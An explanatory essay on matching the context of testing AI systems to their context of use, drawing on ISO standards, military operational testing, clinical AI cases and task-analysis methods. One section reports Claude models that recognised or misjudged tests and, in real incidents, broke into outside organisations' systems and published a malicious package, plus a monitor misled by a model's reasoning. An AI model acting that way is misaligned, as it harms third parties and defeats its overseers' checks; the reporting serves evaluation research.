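# Matching the Context of Test to the Context of Use for AI Systems

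## What "context of test" and "context of use" mean

The context of use of an AI system is the combination of people, goals, tasks, equipment and surroundings in which it works. The context of test is the combination of those same things when the system was tested. Designers of office software were writing about context of use in the 1990s, and military testers have long followed a similar idea under the name of operational testing. Both groups worried that any test measures a system with certain people doing certain tasks in a certain place, while people deciding whether to buy it care about how it will work with other people, on other days and usually in another place.

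Suppose a hospital installs a tool that reads vital signs and laboratory results from the electronic record and warns ward nurses when a patient seems to be deteriorating. The warning appears on a nurse's phone, and the nurse decides whether to go to the bedside, call a doctor or carry on with the medicine round. The developer has tested the tool's model on stored records from other hospitals, where it identified most of the patients who later went to intensive care.

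### The parts of a context of use

The usual definition of "context of use" comes from part 11 of ISO 9241, a series of standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on how people work with interactive systems. The first edition, *Ergonomic requirements for office work with visual display terminals (VDTs)* (1998), listed users, tasks, equipment (hardware, software and materials) and the physical and social environments. The current edition, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), defines it as a "combination of users, goals and tasks, resources, and environment", and a note divides the environment into technical, physical, social, cultural and organisational parts.

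Replacing "equipment" with "resources" widens the list, because resources include the time and human effort available for a task as well as the devices. A nurse with ten patients and a nurse with four may carry the same phone and still work in different contexts.

ISO's term "users" also covers more than the people who operate a system. It includes those who use the system's output and those who maintain it or train others on it. So the doctor who takes the nurse's call is a user of the warning tool, even if the doctor has never seen the screen. A draft revision of a companion standard, ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), divides users into primary users (the nurses), secondary users (whoever keeps the tool running) and indirect users (the doctor).

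Goals and tasks are separate entries because a goal is an intended outcome and a task is one way of achieving it. On the ward, the goal is that staff reach a deteriorating patient in time. Acknowledging an alert on a phone is a task, or a small part of one, that serves this goal. In 1998, ISO advised against describing tasks solely by the functions a product offers. Developers can easily make this mistake because those functions are what they know best. Under the ISO draft, the analyst records what triggers each task, what steps it contains and, where relevant, how often it occurs, how long it takes, how much mental work it demands and what happens if someone does it wrong.

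The surroundings can matter as much as the device. The draft's example is a winter cold enough for gloves, which make typing difficult. Indoors, the equivalents are noise, lighting and time of day. The social and organisational part of the context covers roles, work practices, rules and whether people work alone or in a group. For the ward tool, this includes who may call whom at three in the morning and how the person who answers tends to react to a false alarm.

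There is no formula for how much of this to include in a description. The ISO revision's drafters acknowledge that it is always somewhat uncertain which characteristics will affect use, and they leave the extent of the description to judgement.

ISO concludes from the definition that usability is an outcome of use, not an attribute of a product, so the same product can be highly usable in one context and much less so in another. The same reasoning applies to the benefit people get from an AI system. The number of patients the nurses reach in time depends on the whole ward, including the tool, whereas the model's hit rate on stored records depends on the model and those records.

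In a note to the 1998 edition, ISO explained that the context of use consists of the parts of the work system that the tester treats as given. If the hospital wants to know whether the tool helps nurses who have had the usual half-hour briefing, the briefing is part of the context. But if it wants to know whether a full day's training would make the tool more useful, it is testing the training, and everything else is context. Two teams can therefore write different but correct context descriptions for the same ward.

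For AI, the National Academies' *HSI Processes and Measures of Human-AI Team Collaboration and Performance* (2022), written to advise the US Air Force, extended the description of context of use. It added how work is divided between people and machines, and the range and complexity of situations that can arise. It recommended field observation and interviews with practitioners as the best way to learn about these factors, and reported that AI developers did not commonly do this kind of analysis.

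### The same list on the day of the test

"Context of test" is a less established term. ISO/IEC's *Common Industry Format (CIF) for Usability Test Reports* lists the "context of the test" among the main things to record, alongside the participants and their tasks. The simplest way to use the idea is to fill in the ISO list twice, once for the test and once for the use, and compare the columns. The comparison below does this for the developer's test on stored records and the invented ward tool.

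| Part of the context | On the ward | In the developer's test |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Nurses, the doctors they call, the staff who maintain the tool | Nobody |
| Goals and tasks | Reach a deteriorating patient in time, while also giving medicines and answering call bells | Pick out the records of patients who later went to intensive care |
| Equipment and other resources | Ward phones, the live electronic record, a few spare minutes | A server and a complete set of records |
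| Physical surroundings | Noise, night shifts, patients behind closed doors | None |
| Social and organisational surroundings | Staffing levels, rules on who may call whom, attitudes to false alarms | None |

The right-hand column is mostly empty. The test still has some value, because a model that failed on stored records would be a poor choice for a ward, but the test provides almost no information about nurses.

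The most useful procedure for filling in the right-hand column deliberately comes from *Usability Context Analysis* (Thomas and Bevan, 1996), a handbook from Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In the handbook, this column is called the "Context of Evaluation" and comes third in a sequence. First, a small group of people with a stake in the product describes the real context of use, without considering what a test could reproduce. Second, an analyst goes through the description and marks each item yes, no or maybe, according to whether the result could change if the test differed from real use on that item. Third, the team decides what to do about each yes and maybe.

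A test can control an item by fixing it (admitting only nurses who have attended the briefing) or by varying it deliberately (running the test by day and again by night). It can also monitor an item, such as years of nursing experience, by letting it vary and reporting the values. The handbook's other two labels, "Real" and "Ignored", have roughly their ordinary meanings.

The order of the steps matters because people who start from the test budget tend to describe a context of use that fits it. Thomas and Bevan wanted an honest description recorded first, so that any decision to ignore something would rest on accurate information about it and a later reader could see the gap between test and use. They acknowledged as a weakness that each yes, no or maybe is an expert's judgement, which nobody can check.

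On this account, the tester tries to match only the items that could change the result, and records the rest.

### Operational testing

Military testing draws a similar distinction. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report on testing in the US Department of the Air Force, describes two traditional kinds of test. Developmental testing checks components, subsystems and the integration of hardware with software against technical specifications and the contract. Operational testing measures whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system, in the environment where the service plans to use it.

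Aircraft systems went through developmental testing and then operational testing, as separate phases. A system that failed developmental testing went back to the engineers. One that failed operational testing returned to the developmental phase, and one that passed both went into service.

In the hospital, component testing would show that the model ranks stored cases well and that a warning reaches the phone within seconds. An operational test would put the tool on a working ward with its ordinary staff and measure whether they get to sick patients sooner. The tool could pass every component test and still fail the operational test, for instance if the nurses have muted their phones.

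The National Academies committee concluded that testing can't be divided cleanly into phases for AI. Deployed models are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data, so developers have to keep retraining them and re-evaluate each retrained model under both the old and new conditions. The two kinds of test are still different, but developers can no longer assume that one finishes before the other starts, or that both finish before the system enters service.

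Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Armed Forces*) defines operational test and evaluation as field testing weapons, equipment or munitions, or any of their key components, "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether they are effective and suitable for combat use "by typical military users". The definition also includes evaluating the results.

The word "typical" excludes a test that relies on the manufacturer's engineers or a hand-picked crew, though Congress did not define "typical" or "realistic" in that section. The section also mentions a key component, so a component can have an operational test of its own. The users and the conditions determine which kind of test it is, regardless of the size of the thing being tested.

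A neighbouring section, the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, adds binding requirements to the definition. A major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production until its initial operational testing is complete. An assessment based exclusively on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not count as operational testing. The contractor's employees may help conduct the test only to the extent that the Pentagon plans for them to help operate, maintain or support the system in combat. This limit matches the context of test to the context of use by keeping the contractor's role in the test within its planned role in combat.

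None of this binds a hospital, and even for the military it sets only general requirements. The details are in guidance such as the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which left out generative AI when it was issued. Still, the legal wording is easy to adapt to a hospital. A field test of the ward tool would use typical nurses, including the agency nurse on a first night shift, under realistic ward conditions.

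### The ARLIS recommendation

The advice to match the context of test to the context of use comes, in nearly those words, from *Should you Rely on That AI?*, ARLIS's report of a workshop on 28 January 2021. ARLIS is the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security at the University of Maryland, a research centre that works for the US Department of Defense. It brought together people from industry and universities, several of them former defence officials, to discuss operational testing of AI and autonomous systems. The report makes nine recommendations on how testing should change and how to get operators to trust and adopt the systems. Its pages are marked "NOT FOR PUBLIC RELEASE", although ARLIS posts the file openly.

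ARLIS's fourth recommendation is to match the context of test to the context of use. It asks for a suite of test cases that covers every critical aspect of the operational context. Writing those cases requires workflow analysis, which systematically describes how people do the work, and an understanding of who on a team is responsible for what and how its members depend on one another. ARLIS also wants testers to draw on cognitive science to learn how novices and trained experts make decisions, how they balance risk, and which biases affect them.

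The second paragraph lists four methods. Testers can put the technology into field exercises, where real users operate it in a realistic setting, or into wargames, where people make decisions in a simulated conflict. They can also have the fielded application passively record data while operators work as usual, which ARLIS finds especially attractive because it does not disturb anyone. Finally, they can use simulation to study how operators and the technology interact, although ARLIS insists elsewhere in the report that simulation should never completely replace testing with operators.

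The evidence for this recommendation is thin. It records what experienced people believed, without an experiment or a worked example to support it. The closest thing to a case study in the report is its account of JAGUAR and RSPACE, two Pentagon research efforts to automate air operations planning. The military programme meant to use their tools never adopted them, and ARLIS says "anecdotally" that operators did not understand or trust the plans. ARLIS also develops new kinds of operational testing, so it is hardly a neutral judge of whether the Pentagon needs more.

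The main complaint at the workshop was that developers treat the human as an afterthought. Oddly, when ARLIS paraphrases the legal definition of operational testing in its main text, it keeps the requirement for realistic conditions but leaves out the one for typical users, which appears only in a footnote.

Thomas and Bevan had written down most of this advice a quarter of a century before ARLIS, for paint programs and cash machines, so its core doesn't depend on ARLIS's authority. ARLIS added the list of means, which suits settings where testing in a usability laboratory can't replace testing in the field.

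### Three kinds of validity

People who argue over whether a test was "valid" are often arguing about different things. Suppose the hospital turns on the warning tool in March, and by June fewer ward patients arrive in intensive care as emergencies.

Internal validity concerns whether the AI caused the difference. The hospital may also have hired six nurses in April, or the winter infections may have passed. Observing a similar ward without the tool over the same months would help separate the AI's effect from these other causes.

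External validity concerns whether the result holds elsewhere: in a smaller hospital, say, or on the same ward the following January.

Ecological validity, as used here, is how closely a test resembled the setting of use, though psychologists dispute what the term should mean. The March trial has very high ecological validity because it took place in the setting itself, but it may still provide little evidence about cause.

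Suppose instead that the developer invites nurses to a training room, gives them simulated patients and randomly chooses which nurses use the tool. If the nurses with the tool respond faster, the tool is very probably the reason. But none of the nurses had a medicine round to finish, and the gain might disappear entirely on a real ward.

Matching contexts mostly means making a test resemble real use (ecological validity) in the hope that its results will hold there (external validity). That hope is reasonable, but resemblance doesn't guarantee that the results will carry over. A lifelike test can leave out the one condition that matters, while a bare laboratory result may hold up well if the missing surroundings make no difference. Thomas and Bevan put so much effort into documentation because a prospective buyer who can see the test conditions in detail can judge how far the results apply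 to their own case.

Realism can also reduce internal validity, because conditions on a working ward change during the test. Even a test on the right ward with the right nurses can differ from use in how long it lasts. ISO cautioned in 1998 that measurements over short periods may miss infrequent events, such as intermittent system errors, that have a large effect on use. For example, a two-week trial of the warning tool could easily include no network failures.

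## How a test result fails to carry over to use

A test result fails to carry over when a difference between test and use changes the result. The difference can be in the inputs, the process around the tool, or the people who use it. A newer cause is that some AI models now infer whether they are being tested and adjust their behavior accordingly.

### Different inputs

Suppose the ward tool judges 96% of clear cases correctly and 70% of hard ones. A clear case might be a patient with one illness and a full set of readings. A hard one might be a patient with three illnesses and half the readings missing. The tool's overall accuracy, A, is the average of the two figures, weighted by how common each kind of case is:

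A = pc + (1 − p)h

The tool's overall accuracy is A = pc + (1 − p)h, where p is the share of clear cases, c is the accuracy on clear cases and h is the accuracy on hard ones. If 80% of the developer's test records are clear, A is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.70, or 90.8%. On a ward where only half the patients are clear cases, A is 83%. The tool's accuracy on each kind of patient is the same as before, but its errors have risen from about 9 in 100 to 17 in 100.

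A hospital that knows its own mix of patients can do this calculation before buying anything, but only if the developer publishes c and h separately, not just the single figure of 90.8%. The result is accurate only if the ward's hard cases are about as hard as those in the test, which is an optimistic assumption if the test left out whole groups of patients.

Google's eye-screening tool had a more severe version of the problem in Thailand. The tool examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Nurses in Thai clinics had been taking the photographs and sending them to a specialist elsewhere, and an answer could take ten weeks. The tool was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle answer within ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System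 Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses in eleven clinics to study the tool. The visits continued for eight months, according to Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to refuse any photograph below a quality threshold. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reported that the tool rejected more than a fifth of their images. The patients in those images got no result from the tool, and an accuracy figure based only on accepted photographs leaves them out.

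Beede's team did its fieldwork alongside a trial of the tool's performance. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) later reported results from what appears to be the same trial, covering 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. For sight-threatening disease, the tool was 94.7% accurate and the retina specialists who checked its images were 93.5% accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. The tool detected 91.4% of patients with such disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists. So the tool could match a specialist's accuracy and still frustrate nurses, probably in some of the same clinics.

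The same system was still rejecting many photographs after it had screened about 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a random sample of 4,537 photographs from 45 sites, which US ophthalmologists graded. Among usable photographs, the system caught 97.0% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the rest. But it rejected 20.9% of the photographs as unusable, while the ophthalmologists rejected only 13.1%. The sample also left out photographs on which the graders could not agree, which were presumably among the harder ones. Several of the researchers worked for Google or its sister company Verily.

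The Indian figures show how case mix affects the overall rejection rate in real patients. The tool rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% from everyone else. About a third of the sample was over 60, so the overall rate was 20.9%. If two-thirds of a clinic's patients were over 60, the same rates for each age group would give an overall rate of about 27%, with no change to the software or the camera.

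Image quality also depends on who takes the photograph. The Hospitalist reported on a study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were unusable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. The specialist clinics had a photographer trained in eye imaging, while the primary care sites relied on medical assistants. The patients differed too, so training may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer who collects test images only from specialist clinics will underestimate how often the tool fails to produce a result in primary care.

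### A different process around the tool

The effect of a rejected photograph on a Thai patient depended on the clinic's procedure. At first, every patient with an unusable image was automatically referred to an ophthalmologist, which could mean another day off work and a journey to another town. Beede's team then changed the protocol, but not the model, so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected image alongside the patient's medical record before anyone travelled. This spared some patients the trip.

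The laboratory tests also had not reproduced the clinics' internet connection. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. When slow uploads hold up the queue, the time the model takes to analyse an image hardly matters. One nurse told MIT Technology Review that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

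Process can also leak into the test data and make a model look better than it is, as may have happened with the Epic sepsis model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

The usual score for such models is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic reported an AUROC range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

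In 2021 Wong and others published an independent validation that found an AUROC of 0.63. *Identification and Validation of an Explainable Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives the cohort size as 27,697 people. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were right. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs at other hospitals from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The meta-analysis pooled three studies with 922,754 people in total and found an AUROC of 0.65, with almost none of the variation between sites explained by chance.

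*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons that may have contributed to the large difference between Epic's figures and the outside figures. One is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that jumps after the order looks like a successful prediction in stored records, but on a ward it alerts the doctor to something they have just acted on. Epic had also judged the model against outcome labels that did not follow clinical criteria for sepsis, so part of the gap came from measuring a different outcome. Nobody has worked out how much each reason contributed.

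Epic released a second version in 2022, which addressed these problems and could adapt to each hospital's past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, all of which used locally adapted versions. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. The first version is therefore technically superseded, although more than a hundred organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

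The second version's results still varied by hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the hospital in Michigan needed to alert at a score of 14, while the Emory hospitals in Georgia could alert at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer cases. At the 60% level, there were roughly three to seven false alarms for each true one, depending on the site. The study also excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases because these patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before any blood count was available. The headline figures therefore may not apply to these patients, whom emergency doctors see first.

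### Different users

A person working with a tool can catch its mistakes but can also throw out its correct answers. Let a be the tool's accuracy, o the share of correct outputs that the user overturns, and r the share of wrong outputs that the user corrects. The share of cases that end up right, J, is then:

J = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)r

The first term counts the correct outputs that survive the user, and the second counts the errors that the user rescues.

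Suppose the users of two tools each overturn 2% of correct outputs. The first tool is 95% accurate, but its mistakes are hard to spot and users correct only a fifth of them. J, the share of final outputs that are correct, is then 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 94.1%. The second tool is 90% accurate, but users correct four-fifths of its mistakes, so J is 96.2%. A buyer comparing accuracy scores would choose the first tool, although the second produces more correct final outputs.

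The 95%-accurate tool would do slightly better if nobody checked its answers, because in every hundred cases its users discard about two correct answers and correct only one error. A user improves on the tool only when (1 − a)r is larger than ao, which for this tool means catching more than 38% of its errors.

The numbers here are invented, but the point comes from Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, a summary of a conference session in Seoul. They wrote that a 95% reliable system whose gaps people struggle to fix may be much less reliable in practice than a 90% reliable one that works well with its users. They offered no data for this and called measuring the trade-off an open problem. They added that many military systems rely on a person to step in when the machine is wrong, and that testers rarely check whether the person does.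 Testers also often ignore cases where the person overturns a correct output.

Measuring r is slow because a tool that is 95% accurate shows its user only about five mistakes in a hundred cases. Helmer and colleagues estimate that for most systems a tester can get tens of participants at best. Both o and r also vary within the same person. They will differ between the start of a nurse's shift and ten hours later, so the comparison should include the earlier columns on staffing and surroundings.

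Using the formula also means assuming that a is the same in use as in the test. This assumption fails for a chatbot because the user writes the input. In a University of Oxford trial, members of the public used chatbots to help them assess a medical problem. The chatbots had identified medical issues with 95% accuracy in the laboratory, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. When volunteers asked the questions, the results were worse than with a Google search, which Science News attributes to how the volunteers prompted the chatbots.

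Someone with a headache may not know that a stiff neck is worth mentioning. If they leave it out, the chatbot's medical knowledge won't help them, and they may also misread the advice it gives. A score on complete, well-written cases measures that medical knowledge, so it can't be used as *a* in the formula when the user is an anxious person typing at home.

According to Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) in *Reality Check*, arguably the biggest weakness of benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which developers compare models, is that they can't account for how people use an output or act on it. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, compare such tests to a clinical trial and argue that AI also needs something like epidemiology, which would follow what happens across many ordinary users over time. They are launching a testing forum to provide this, so they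 have a stake in the argument. The Oxford result still supports them, at least for chatbots that give medical advice to the public.

### A system that misjudges whether it is in a test

Language models that work on a task for hours reason about whether their surroundings are real, whereas the retinal tool did not consider whether a photograph came from a laboratory or a clinic. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledged in September 2026 that models may recognise an evaluation and behave better during it. The test then makes the model look better behaved than it is in use. But recognition can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that its surroundings are not real and its actions therefore cannot hurt anyone.

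Simulated security exercises built by Anthropic provide direct evidence of the second effect. Finishing the task required going outside its stated limits. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

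A model that behaves badly only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation might be harmless in real use, or it might someday mistake real use for a simulation and behave badly there. Anthropic noted that models can recognize its simulations, for instance because the messages from supposed humans are written by a language model and read that way. Tests rebuilt from real usage should contain fewer such clues, but even a perfect imitation would only show what the model does when it is unsure whether it is being tested.

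The reverse mistake had already happened. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. Each exercise asked the model to find secret information on a fictional company's machine and told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises.

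Anthropic first described this as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. In September, after finding a fourth incident and doing much more analysis, Anthropic withdrew part of that explanation. It concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it had relied too heavily on what they said they believed.

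In the Mythos 5 run, the model published a malicious software package in a public library used by programmers worldwide, and fifteen real machines installed it. Early on, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable, but it then concluded that the internet it could see was fake. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its steps.

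A false belief about the setting can't fully explain the model's behavior, though. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan and added stronger signs that the systems were real. The model then said they might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it continued beyond the exercise's limits just as often, in about 45% of replays. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to publish it.

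Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached a real company, whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target, but wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part. In replays, adding a business registration record as proof that the company was real made no difference. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model acted on the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Testers therefore need to tell the model whose systems it may act on, as well as whether its surroundings are real. None of the instructions in the four incidents specified whose systems were in bounds.

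The confusion could also affect the software monitoring the model. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems over the Mythos 5 record, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the model's written reasoning included and about half with it removed. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted any of this. The company had never run a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. It found no single root cause, but suggests that training may have made matters worse. Many of the training environments are simulated or cut off from the real world, so the models may tend to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

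### Whether a capable enough model makes context unimportant

Someone might object that these problems are temporary, because a sufficiently capable model would read the blurred photograph, ask about the stiff neck and recognize a real server. On this view, testers could stop worrying about the setting.

A better model can prevent much of the loss in accuracy that comes from a change in inputs. The mix of cases matters only because the tool does worse on hard cases than on clear ones. In the first example, moving from the test records to the ward lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points. If the tool's accuracy on hard cases rose from 70% to 95%, the same move would lower it by only 0.3 points. In practice, Epic's second sepsis model was better than its first and improved results at every site.

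But a more accurate model would not speed up image uploads or settle the threshold for recalling a patient. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes how researchers ran an AI system for reading mammograms at twelve breast screening sites in London without letting it affect patients' care. They tracked how many women the system would have recalled for further tests, and adjusted the threshold to suit local conditions as they went. How many recalls are acceptable depends partly on how many follow-up appointments a clinic can offer, which the model can't determine from the image.

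For users, the second formula counts against this reply. As a approaches 1, J approaches 1 − o, so J is limited by how often the user overturns correct answers. Suppose the tool is 99% accurate and the user still overturns 2% of its correct outputs. Even if the user catches every error the tool makes, J is only about 98%, which is worse than the tool alone, and the user introduced all the remaining errors. Removing the user would create a new context of use, which needs its own test. It may not be an option in the military, since Helmer and colleagues expect people to remain accountable for what these systems do. A better chatbot might well draw out the missing symptom, but finding out requires a trial with people who leave symptoms out.

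The Claude incidents support the reply less than they first seemed to. One of the models, an internal research model and the newest of the three in the July account, realised without prompting that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic said cautiously that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better. But when Anthropic later replayed the incident from the moment at which the research model had stopped, the same model stopped in only about 5.5% of replays, so the original outcome looks like luck. Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in the comparison, stopped in about 14%.

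Newer models did not always behave better than older ones. In the simulated exercises, Mythos 5 did far worse than the older Opus 4.6, which took a severely harmful action in 21% of runs. Anthropic thinks this is partly because it trained Mythos 5 without some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It had worried that these training exercises made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them much more usable.

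## Analysing the workflow to find what must be tested

Workflow analysis starts with observing the work and describing it. The tester then uses that description to identify the conditions a test has to reproduce. A few days of observing work in the Thai eye clinics would probably have revealed the obstacles there before anyone tried the tool on a patient. The National Academies use that case to illustrate a lesson that AI developers keep having to relearn.

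### From a boundary to a checked description

The analyst first decides where the work starts and stops. For the ward tool, a sensible boundary runs from the moment someone starts measuring a patient's vital signs to the moment a rapid response team (specialists who come to patients in trouble on ordinary wards) reaches the bed. The nurse first meets the product when a warning reaches the phone, but the analysis starts earlier because the tool can only score readings that somebody has taken and entered. It also covers the response, because a warning does no good until somebody acts on it. The analyst leaves out how intensive care allocates its beds and records that choice.

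The wider boundary adds more users. For *Why vital signs observations are delayed and interrupted on acute hospital wards*, Hope, Dall'Ora and colleagues (2025) watched staff take 715 sets of vital signs on sixteen wards in the south of England. Registered nurses took half of the sets, healthcare assistants 30% and student nurses 20%. A test with only registered nurses would leave out the people who produce the other half of the tool's data.

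The next step is to observe the work. Hope's two observers followed staff in two-hour sessions, 128 hours in all, and logged every activity and interruption on a tablet as it happened. After training, their timings of a set of readings differed by about three seconds on average. They also asked the nurses whether being watched had changed what they did. Nurses said it had in only five of the 64 sessions, though people may not notice such changes. Every session fell between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., so the study doesn't cover night shifts.

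An observer in a hospital also needs a rule for what to do on seeing a patient in danger. For *Patterns of behaviour in nursing staff actioning the afferent limb* (Smith, Cartwright and colleagues, 2020), an experienced critical care nurse spent 300 hours observing on the wards of one English hospital. If his own count of a patient's breathing changed the patient's risk level, he told the nurse responsible, and then more senior staff if necessary. This was reasonable, but it sometimes changed the work he was there to record.

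Interviews go better after some observation, because the interviewer can ask about things they have seen. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), written for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, lays out a 90-minute interview. The first half hour covers the person's job, hardest tasks and existing tools, and the remaining hour covers how an automated partner could help or get in the way. Here are some of the guide's questions, with what a tester on the ward might listen for.

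| Question in the MITRE guide | What the answer can give a ward tester |
|---|---|
| Of your main tasks, "which ones are the most difficult, cognitively?" | The decisions that deserve most of the test cases |
| "What are the biggest system anomalies you worry about?" | Faults to stage, such as a monitor that freezes |
| Describe "a time when you were confused about what your system was doing" | Alerts whose cause the nurse could not see |
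| "Can you think of a time that you needed to improvise?" | Workarounds that no procedure mentions |
| "What would you not want your robot/digital team member to do?" | Actions that staff would resist or override |

When an answer stays general, the interviewer asks for an example. McDermott and colleagues set a minimum of three to five experienced people per role and recommend more. That minimum looks low for a hospital. In *Impact of using data from electronic protocols in nursing performance management*, Hope, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) stopped hearing anything new only at their sixteenth interview with nursing staff at one hospital.

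The analyst then breaks the work into steps and marks each decision, meaning any point where a competent person could reasonably act in more than one way. For each decision, the analyst records who makes it, what they know at the time and what happens if they choose wrongly.

Finally, the workers check the result. McDermott and colleagues suggest giving each person the notes of their own interview to correct. It also helps to go through the whole description with someone who wasn't interviewed and ask when the work last differed from it. Managers who know the work mainly from the procedure they wrote make poor checkers.

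### Four methods for breaking work down

In *Task analysis methods*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues cite a count of more than a hundred approaches in the literature. A tester can get most of what they need from four of them.

Hierarchical task analysis splits a goal into subgoals and those into operations, which are the actions a person or machine performs. Each split has a plan that gives the order of the steps and the conditions for doing them. On the ward, the top goal is that staff reach a deteriorating patient in time. The plan might be: take, enter and score the vital signs every four hours; if the score crosses the threshold, alert the nurse, who assesses the patient; if the nurse is worried, call the doctor; if the doctor can't come, call the response team.

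An analyst could go on splitting steps into smaller ones forever, so the method needs a stopping rule. One option is to multiply the probability that a step fails by how serious the failure would be, and stop when the product is tolerably small. SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), written for aviation, includes this rule with a warning that analysts can usually only estimate the two numbers. A mistake in fetching the blood pressure machine rarely harms anyone, so the analyst stops there. Counting breaths needs closer analysis, because when Smith and colleagues compared their observer's count with the chart on 37 occasions, the observer's count put the patient in a higher risk level than the chart did 17 times.

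Hierarchical task analysis dates from 1967 and began as a way to work out what training people needed. Stanton (2006), in *Hierarchical task analysis*, lists later uses including error prediction and workload assessment. It produces a complete outline of the work that other methods can build on. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, in a toolkit page titled *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, says the method takes a lot of time when the task is large and describes more than it analyses. The second drawback matters less to a tester, who mostly wants the description, than to a designer looking for a solution. A bigger limitation for testing, as *Cognitive task analysis* (2006) points out, is that a list of steps often includes too little about how people think.

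Goal-directed task analysis starts from the same goals but identifies what a person has to know for each decision. Mica Endsley, an engineer closely associated with the method, sorts this knowledge into three levels: what the person must perceive, understand from it, and predict. A nurse deciding whether to call a doctor needs to perceive the patient's breathing rate and how old the reading is. She has to understand whether that rate is normal for this patient, who may have chronic lung disease, and predict whether he will get worse before the next ward round.

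The method produces a list of information requirements, and each one suggests a test case in which that information is missing, late or wrong. By design, the list excludes how staff get the information today, so much of it remains usable when the equipment changes. The method requires repeated interviews with experts, who may describe what they would ideally know and forget how often they decide without it. It also provides little information about timing.

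Cognitive work analysis grew out of Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente's work on systems such as nuclear plants, where dangerous events are often ones nobody has planned for. The analyst describes the constraints on the work and leaves open how people act within them. A full analysis covers the purposes and resources of the workplace, the tasks, the possible strategies for each task, the division of work between people and machines, and the skills the work requires.

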